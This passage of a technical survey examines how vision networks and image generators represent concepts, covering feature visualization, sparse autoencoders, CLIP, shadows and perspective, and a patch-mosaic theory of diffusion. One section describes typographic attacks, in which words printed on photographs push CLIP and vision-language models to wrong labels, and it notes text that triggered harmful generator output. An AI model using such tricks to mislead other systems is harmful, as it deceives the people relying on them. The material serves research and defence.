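That conclusion may be too strong. Photographs of one class also share backgrounds, such as water behind ships, which a good visualization of the object need not reproduce. Low similarity is expected in the early layers, where units respond to edges and colours. Low similarity in the middle layers is harder to explain, because we would expect a picture of a cat to activate units for ears or fur there. The test also covers only visualizations of last-layer units. A visualization of a curve detector in block 3b passes through far fewer layers, so it has less opportunity to take an unusual path.

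### Why an extreme picture cannot guarantee an explanation

Feature visualization also has a mathematical limit. It looks for the input where a function is highest, and sometimes the one where it is lowest, but these points do not determine the values in between. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰ both go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9, f is 0.9 and g is only about 0.12.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Someone who always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two extreme pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because some other network with the same extremes will always make the prediction at least that far off. A better guarantee requires very restrictive assumptions, for instance that the activation depends on a single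 input number and follows a straight line.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't rule out that visualizations are informative about the networks people train. The human experiments suggest that they describe a unit's strongest responses and little else. People scored 82% when choosing between extreme photographs but were near chance at the 99th percentile.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other evidence to confirm them. The case for curve detectors in InceptionV1 meets this standard, because researchers also tested the units on artificial curves and examined their weights. The original case for 4e:55 as a mixture meets it less well, because it relied mainly on visualizations. But the V-shape interpretation also began with images that strongly activate the unit, so it needs tests at lower activations as much as the original interpretation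 does.

### Random directions and random networks

Neither of the two-photograph experiments compared units with random directions. A score of 80% means that a unit's extreme pictures are predictable, but the extreme pictures for a random mixture of units might be predictable too. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that above-chance scores do not rule out concepts that are spread over several units.

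Bau and colleagues' rotation test on AlexNet suggests that people would do worse with random mixtures of units than with single units. But the test counted only concepts on its list, while a participant can use any pattern, even one without a name. If people scored 78% on random mixtures, single units would hardly be special, whereas a score of 55% would be strong evidence that they are.

Sparse autoencoders need a further control because they return a dictionary of features for any activations, even those of an untrained network. Researchers have run this control on language models by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Some features of the trained models clearly came from learning, but researchers often could not tell from the usual summary scores whether a dictionary had captured such features.

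One proposed explanation is that the input already contains many sparse concepts and a random network largely preserves them. The same could happen with pictures. A random filter gives similar outputs for all patches of clear blue sky, so an autoencoder could find a "blue sky" direction in an untrained network. People would describe this direction correctly and predict its activations well, even though it would reflect only the similarity of the patches.

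The vision studies that used random weights give some reassurance. Chen and colleagues' probes for depth and objects did much worse on a random U-Net than on Stable Diffusion, and Dravid and colleagues found few matching units between random networks. But these controls concern probes and shared units, so they don't show how many sparse features of a random image network people would accept as meaningful. Researchers could measure this by mixing such features into a test without telling the participants.

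### Dictionaries that disagree

If a dictionary lists the concepts a network uses, retraining the autoencoder should give roughly the same list. Different teams have obtained different dictionaries from the same language model, but they may have used different dictionary sizes and settings, so this is weaker evidence of instability than different results from one team's repeated runs would be.

A small example shows how repeated runs could disagree even with identical settings. Suppose a layer has four units, for red, blue, circle and square, and every picture shows one coloured shape. A red circle gives the activations (1, 0, 1, 0). An autoencoder with four directions, which may use up to two at a time, can learn either of these dictionaries:

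| Dictionary | Directions | Directions used for a red circle | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red, blue, circle, square | red and circle | 0 |
| B | red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square | red circle | 0 |

If training rewards only accurate reconstruction, as in autoencoders that keep only the k largest strengths, neither dictionary scores better. The random starting values may then determine which one training produces. Both give features that people can name and predict, but only A describes colour and shape as separate. Human tests of single features would therefore not reveal this difference.

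Researchers could train several autoencoders on the same activations from a vision network, match each direction with its closest counterpart in the other runs, and count how many recur. Recurrence would not prove that the network uses these directions, because all the runs share the same training objective and could produce the same error.

### Automated scores and their faults

Human tests are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could develop automatic measures. Two simple measures, how concentrated a unit's activation map is and how rarely the unit is active, did not reliably predict how well people would do on the tests.

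The usual alternative is to have AI models write the descriptions and test them. One model writes a description from pictures that activate the unit. Another uses the description to predict which new pictures will activate the unit. The score is the share of correct predictions, or the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

A description's score depends on which pictures are in the test. Suppose a unit responds only to terriers, but its description is "dogs". A test with ten terriers and 90 other pictures, five of which show other breeds, gives a score of 95%, since the description is wrong only about those five. A test with ten terriers and ten other dogs gives 50%, the same as guessing. A high score may therefore mean only that the test was easy. People likewise did much better when the photographs came from the two ends of a unit's range.

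Descriptions based on a unit's strongest examples can also be too narrow. In one language model, a sparse feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to be active on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. A test that includes medium and weak activations can detect this.

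Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 a yes-or-no question, which is an easier test to pass than a prediction test. Surkov and colleagues, by contrast, tested GPT-4o's captions for SDXL Turbo on newly generated pictures.

The scorer can also change the result when the network stays the same. In Cammarata's recount of GPT-2 XL, described in Hindustan Times, the result rose from 1.7% to about 70%. Sampling error cannot account for this rise, because his random sample of 500 units has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. Scoring random directions and an untrained copy of the network with the same tools would show how much of the 70% comes from a more lenient scorer.

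## Tests of understanding with written labels, shadows and new combinations

Even if a description perfectly predicts a unit's activity, the network may not understand what the unit responds to. Researchers disagree about whether networks understand partly because they use different standards. Beckmann and Queloz apply a structural standard to language models, judging them by whether they have internal states that carry the relevant information and use them to produce their output. Other researchers use a behavioural standard, which is whether the output is reliably right in new cases. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) apply a version of it to shadows in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, where they say a model that understands shadows should be able to read the direction of a visible shadow, infer where a missing one would fall, and detect one that points the wrong way.

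In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) write that work by Bhattad, Chen, Du, Zhan and others, which found properties such as depth inside generators, suggests that these models "understand" geometry (quotation marks in the original). Their own study examines finished pictures rather than the inside of the generators.

A generator may represent depth in its middle layers and still draw a crooked street. It may also draw a correct shadow without representing the direction of the light, if the light in most of its training photographs came from the same side.

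### One unit for a photograph, a drawing and a word

CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the picture network of a mid-sized ResNet version. Unit 244 in its penultimate layer responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings, and pictures of the word "spider". By contrast, a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

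The name "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience, where researchers had reported a cell in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. In a note in *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht questions the comparison because CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so abstract features are to be expected, and because one of the neuroscientists behind the original finding now doubts that line of work.

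The evidence for such units includes more than the pictures that activate them most. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues collected about 650 pictures across its whole range of activation, and people labelled them without being told the activations. More than 90% of the pictures with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Pictures of associates such as Mike Pence activated the unit more weakly. Goh and colleagues therefore compare these units to topics. This comparison also fits unit 244, which doesn't distinguish the superhero from the animal.

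Two tests also provide some causal evidence that later computations can use such units. In the first, the researchers increased the activation of single emotion units in the last layer while the network processed a blank picture, and the score for the matching emotion word rose. This test did not include unit 244. In the second, they built an ImageNet classifier that uses only three units per class on average, and the right label was among its top five answers 56.4% of the time.

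### How a written label changes the answer

Goh and colleagues then wrote misleading words on pictures. When they printed "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, the probability of the label "pizza" was 83.7%, and the probability of "chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. They measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a simple classifier on top of CLIP's units. Without added text, the classifier was right 74.2% of the time.

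| Text added | Intended wrong label | Pixels changed | Photographs that got this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The researchers searched for words that work well, so an average word would probably have less effect. But "meow" and the dollar signs do not spell the labels they produce, so the text must act at least partly through its meaning.

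OpenAI, where the researchers worked, attributes this to the same abstraction that makes the units useful. Unit 1330 responds both to piggy banks and to dollar signs. Suppose d is the activation of a dog unit, f is that of this finance unit, and the last layer computes

```
dog score        = 2d
piggy bank score = 3f
```

A photograph of a dog gives d = 1 and f = 0, so "dog" wins by 2 to 0. Adding dollar signs to the photograph raises f to 1, and "piggy bank" wins by 3 to 2, although the dog unit is as active as before. The last layer receives only the value of f, which is the same for a china pig and for written dollar signs. This is why the network can recognise money in photographs, drawings and writing, and why writing can produce the label "piggy bank" when no piggy bank is present.

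The network could in principle avoid the error by using another unit that detects writing and subtracting its activation from the piggy bank score. Later work suggests that the network has the information to do this. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) identifies attention heads that carry text in five versions of CLIP and reduces the attention they give to the picture's patches. This improved object recognition under misleading labels by up to 46.9% and lowered general accuracy by at most 1%. Since the change did so little harm to general accuracy, the network seems to process writing and objects partly separately before combining them in shared units.

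CLIP does well by the structural standard, because its units recognise a subject in very different forms and some of them demonstrably affect its answer. It fails the behavioural standard, because it labels a clearly visible chihuahua as a pizza when "pizza" is written on the picture eight times. But whether that answer is wrong depends on the task. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from the web, and a picture with that writing on it may well have a caption about pizza. People also make more errors when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour (the Stroop effect). They can slow down to compensate, but CLIP cannot, and its error rate on such pictures was very high.

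Text in a picture can still mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists several earlier defences, including retraining CLIP and adding a learned text prefix. Yet *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark, SCAM, on which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) still found the weakness in several state-of-the-art models, many of which use CLIP to process pictures. Image generators face a related problem when they take a picture as input. *Dyslexify* cites work from 2024 in which text in the input picture triggered harmful output, but that work is too old to be evidence about the generators of 2026.

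### Do generated pictures obey perspective?

In a photograph, the edges of a straight road seem to meet at a vanishing point. A simple camera shows a point with coordinates (X, Y, Z), where Z is the distance ahead, at the position (X/Z, Y/Z) in the picture. If a line starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (u, v, w), then after a length s it appears at

((X₀ + su) / (Z₀ + sw), (Y₀ + sv) / (Z₀ + sw))

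As s grows, this approaches (u/w, v/w). This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, so all lines with the same direction lead to the same place in the picture, however far apart they are. Similarly, a point on an object, its shadow and the lamp lie on a straight line, so their images do too. A generator that follows these rules has to coordinate details across the whole picture.

Sarkar and colleagues tested whether generators do this:

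1. They generated pictures with four models, including SDXL and Kandinsky 3, from captions of real photographs, so that both sets showed similar scenes.
2. They trained a classifier on the pixels to separate generated pictures from photographs. For the hardest tests, they kept only pictures on which it was unsure or wrong, because telltale textures could not give these away.
3. They reduced pictures to a geometric description, consisting of the outlines of objects and shadows, the straight lines, or a field of arrows that records the perspective at each position.
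4. They trained one classifier on each kind of description, without the pixels, and tested it on the pictures kept in step 2.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier ranks a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. The geometric classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97 across the tests. On pictures where the pixel classifier scored about 0.5, the best geometric classifiers scored 0.80 to 0.84. Of the indoor SDXL pictures in this difficult group, 54% were detected by all three geometric classifiers and only 2% by none.

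These results show that the geometry of generated pictures differed from that of photographs, but not that it was wrong. A generator might produce more frontal views, or fewer lines and shadows, without breaking any rule of perspective. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of this kind detect generated pictures better than chance, though less well than the trained classifiers. Heat maps from the classifiers often highlighted visible errors, such as two chairs with shadows from different lamps, but these are selected examples. Measuring how far supposedly parallel lines miss a common vanishing point would test more directly whether the geometry is wrong.

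At least one generator of that period looked better by the structural standard, since Chen and colleagues had moved objects in Stable Diffusion's pictures by changing the activations that their depth and object probes read. The two findings are compatible because a network can use a rough depth map to place a building, even if small errors throughout the map make it too imprecise to keep the building's edges straight. "Understands geometry" is therefore too broad a description of either result.

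### Shadows and perspective in newer generators

Newer generators have replaced the ones scored in 2023. Morita and colleagues tested a later model, FLUX.1-Kontext, which edits pictures. They removed one object's shadow from photographs of 458 scenes, and the model had to add it back without any instruction about its direction. Three people judged the results and found that the new shadow fell in the correct direction in 85.9% of scenes.

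The vision-language models in the same study did much worse. When asked whether a missing shadow would fall to the left, to the right or downwards, 19 open models averaged 35.6%, against 33.3% for guessing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 50.8%, and people reached 85.7%. Most of these models could identify the direction of a visible shadow well above chance. When FLUX.1-Kontext drew the missing shadows for them to interpret, their average rose to 58.9%.

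Morita and colleagues tested whether drawing a shadow first makes the question easier whatever the shadow's direction. Accuracy was 65.0% with the direction FLUX.1-Kontext had chosen, 67.9% with the true direction and 30.7% with a random one, so the useful information came from the generator. This is good behavioural evidence for one relation, but it doesn't show which units are responsible. It also concerns only the rough direction of a single shadow in a real photograph, where the rest of the lighting is already correct.

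*ControlVP* (2025) reports that some models, such as Stable Diffusion, still draw parallel lines that do not converge properly at vanishing points, especially in buildings. The best evidence on the newest generators comes from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which uses 801 deliberately hard prompts written with AI help. One prompt is for a picture of a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every hard requirement.

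| Field | Stable Diffusion 3.5 large (2024) | Seedream 5.0 Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| space and perspective | 1.5 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| physical consistency | 1.5 | 13.8 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| scenes that contradict common sense | 1.5 | 24.1 | 23.0 | 27.8 |
| quantity and precision | 1.6 | 10.4 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| all nine fields | 1.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 23.9 |

The newer models do much better than the older one but still fail most of these prompts. Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are difficult for current models, so the scores do not measure how often an ordinary street scene goes wrong. The automatic scoring seems reliable, since it agreed with human answers on 95.3% of 365 questions.

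GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing a program, scored 40.5 overall and 26.7 on space and perspective, though its pictures got a lower aesthetic rating than GPT-Image-2.5's. A program can calculate a vanishing point with the formula above, so we can't tell from reliable behaviour what kind of internal process produced it. This is one reason to keep the structural standard as well.

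### Combinations missing from the training data

It is hard to know whether a combination is new to a model trained on billions of web pictures. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues avoided this problem in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) by training small diffusion models on artificial pictures of simple shapes and leaving some combinations out. For example, the shapes might be circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. If training includes large red circles and the three variants that differ from them in one property, then a large blue triangle differs from the nearest training example in one property, and a small blue triangle differs in two.

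The models first memorised the training pictures. They then learned to produce the missing combinations, starting with those that needed the fewest changes from the training set. By the end they could produce the missing combinations perfectly. The researchers believed nobody had shown this before for a vision problem, even an artificial one.

The ability to combine seemed to appear suddenly, and the researchers explain this by multiplication. If the model gets shape, colour and size right independently, each with probability p, it gets all three right with probability

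p · p · p = p³

Suppose a generator gets each of three properties right with probability p, independently of the others. When p is 0.5, only 12.5% of its pictures are entirely correct. At 0.8 the figure is 51%, and at 0.95 it is 86%. Steady progress on each property can therefore look like a sudden jump in the combination, partly because a picture counts as a success only when everything in it is right.

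Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, plotted how well such models could control each concept over the course of training. The plotted path turned sharply at certain moments. From then on, intervening on a model's internal representations could change the concept, but an ordinary prompt did not yet do so. At this stage, the model would pass a structural test but fail a behavioural test that relied on prompts.

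This suggests that a network may have a concept even when a prompt for it fails. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an intervention can add something that was not there, as when Bau and colleagues put hats on StyleGAN's horses. That is less likely if one simple intervention controls the concept across many pictures. Park and colleagues worked with artificial data and only hypothesize that their findings extend to large generators.

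In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, the strict score of GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, with no change to the image model. Most of this gain need not come from a hidden ability in the image model. The largest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, was on prompts that require a calculation, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and the language model could do the calculation itself and put the result in the prompt. On space and perspective, where words help less, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

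The small models eventually meet the behavioural standard in their own artificial world. Large generators have improved considerably on ordinary combinations. Scores on GenEval, which tests the colours, number and positions of a few objects, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. But on scenes that contradict common sense, even the best image model in the table meets every requirement in just over a quarter of cases. These scores are low partly because a GenOlympiad prompt contains 2.2 hard questions on average, and one mistake fails the whole prompt.

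### Originality without concepts

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives an explanation for new pictures in which the network assembles each one from small patches of its training pictures. New pictures therefore may not be evidence that a generator has learned concepts it can recombine.

Their starting point is a puzzle. Write φ for a training picture, so that its noisy version is a_t · φ + b_t · ε. Given a noisy picture x, the probability that it came from φ is

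W(φ | x) = exp(−‖x − a_t φ‖² / 2b_t²) / (the sum of the same expression over all training pictures)

The estimate of the clean picture with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the training pictures, weighted by these probabilities:

estimate = Σ W(φ | x) · φ

Towards the end of denoising, b_t approaches zero, so even small differences between x and a training picture greatly reduce that picture's weight. Nearly all the weight then falls on a single picture. A network that did its training task perfectly would therefore reproduce only training pictures, so any original picture must come from a limit on what the network can compute.

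Kamb and Ganguli consider two limits that follow from the design of convolutional networks. The first is locality. The estimate for a pixel p depends only on x_p, the patch of the noisy picture around it. The best estimate under this limit has the same form, but it compares patches instead of whole pictures:

estimate at p = Σ W(φ_p | x_p) · φ(p)

Here φ_p is the patch at the same place in the training picture, and φ(p) is the pixel at its centre. Two distant pixels can now settle on different training pictures. The second limit is translation symmetry. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so away from the borders it has no information about where a patch is. The sum must then include every patch P from every position in every training picture:

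estimate at p = Σ W(P | x_p) · (centre of P)

If the denoising process converges, each pixel in the final image equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the area around that pixel. Kamb and Ganguli call such an image a patch mosaic.

Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of three by three pixels. Every training patch is therefore entirely black or entirely white, so the only requirement for a finished picture is that each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this requirement, because a patch centred on a black pixel contains six black pixels and three white ones. Stripes one pixel wide don't, because that patch would contain three black pixels and six white ones. The number of pictures that meet the requirement grows exponentially with picture size.

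### How well the mosaic theory predicts real networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The only part of the formula that needed fitting was the patch size, which they calibrated to the network for each stage of denoising. The patches start large and shrink to a few pixels. The table gives the median r², the share of the variation in the network's pixel values that the theory accounts for.

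| Network | Digits (MNIST) | Clothes (FashionMNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| U-Net | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher values for its best model on some datasets, such as 0.95 for CIFAR-10. For the U-Net on faces, the version without translation symmetry fits better. A U-Net can determine a pixel's position from the whole picture, including its borders, and eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places.

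The theory also predicts particular mistakes. The networks trained on clothes sometimes draw trousers with three legs or shirts with three sleeves, and the formula often produces the same extra leg or sleeve from the same noise. Late in the process, patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

The fit is weaker for a U-Net with self-attention, because self-attention breaks the theory's assumption of locality. On CIFAR-10, the median r² falls to 0.77 over 100 pictures, compared with 0.48 for the formula that reproduces whole training pictures. In the largest group of cases, the theory's mosaic and the network's picture have similar colours in similar places, but the network's picture shows a recognisable object and a smoother background. The theory may therefore explain less than an r² of 0.77 suggests,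 because r² measures agreement between pixel values, and a brown smudge can match most pixels of a brown horse without having legs or a head.

The tests also used pictures of about 32 by 32 pixels and networks without text prompts. Diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1 use attention in every block, so locality doesn't hold for them either. The theory is therefore out of date as a direct account of how 2026 generators work, and it can't explain a wrong number of legs in their pictures in the same way.

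It still weakens an argument that people often make from pictures alone. For small convolutional networks, novelty requires no concept of a shirt or a leg, since a formula that compares patches produces nearly the same novel pictures. Even the church generator's refusal to draw doors in the sky would be unsurprising in a mosaic, because few training patches show a door surrounded by sky. (That generator is a GAN, so the derivation does not apply to it.)

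However, the theory doesn't rule out concept units, because it predicts what the network outputs but not how the layers compute it. A network might do the patch comparison with units for edges and sleeves. These networks fail the behavioural standard whenever they draw a third trouser leg, but whether they meet the structural standard remains open until someone examines their layers.

The experiments on missing combinations could help decide between the two explanations. If the training images include red triangles and blue circles but no blue triangles, no training patch contains a sharp blue corner. Such a corner is still possible under the mosaic theory, because a finished patch only has to be closer to its training patch than to any other. But researchers could calculate the picture that the formula gives for each left-out combination and compare it with the trained network's picture.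 If the network drew clean blue triangles where the formula gave blue shapes with rounded or broken corners, the network would have to be doing more than comparing patches.
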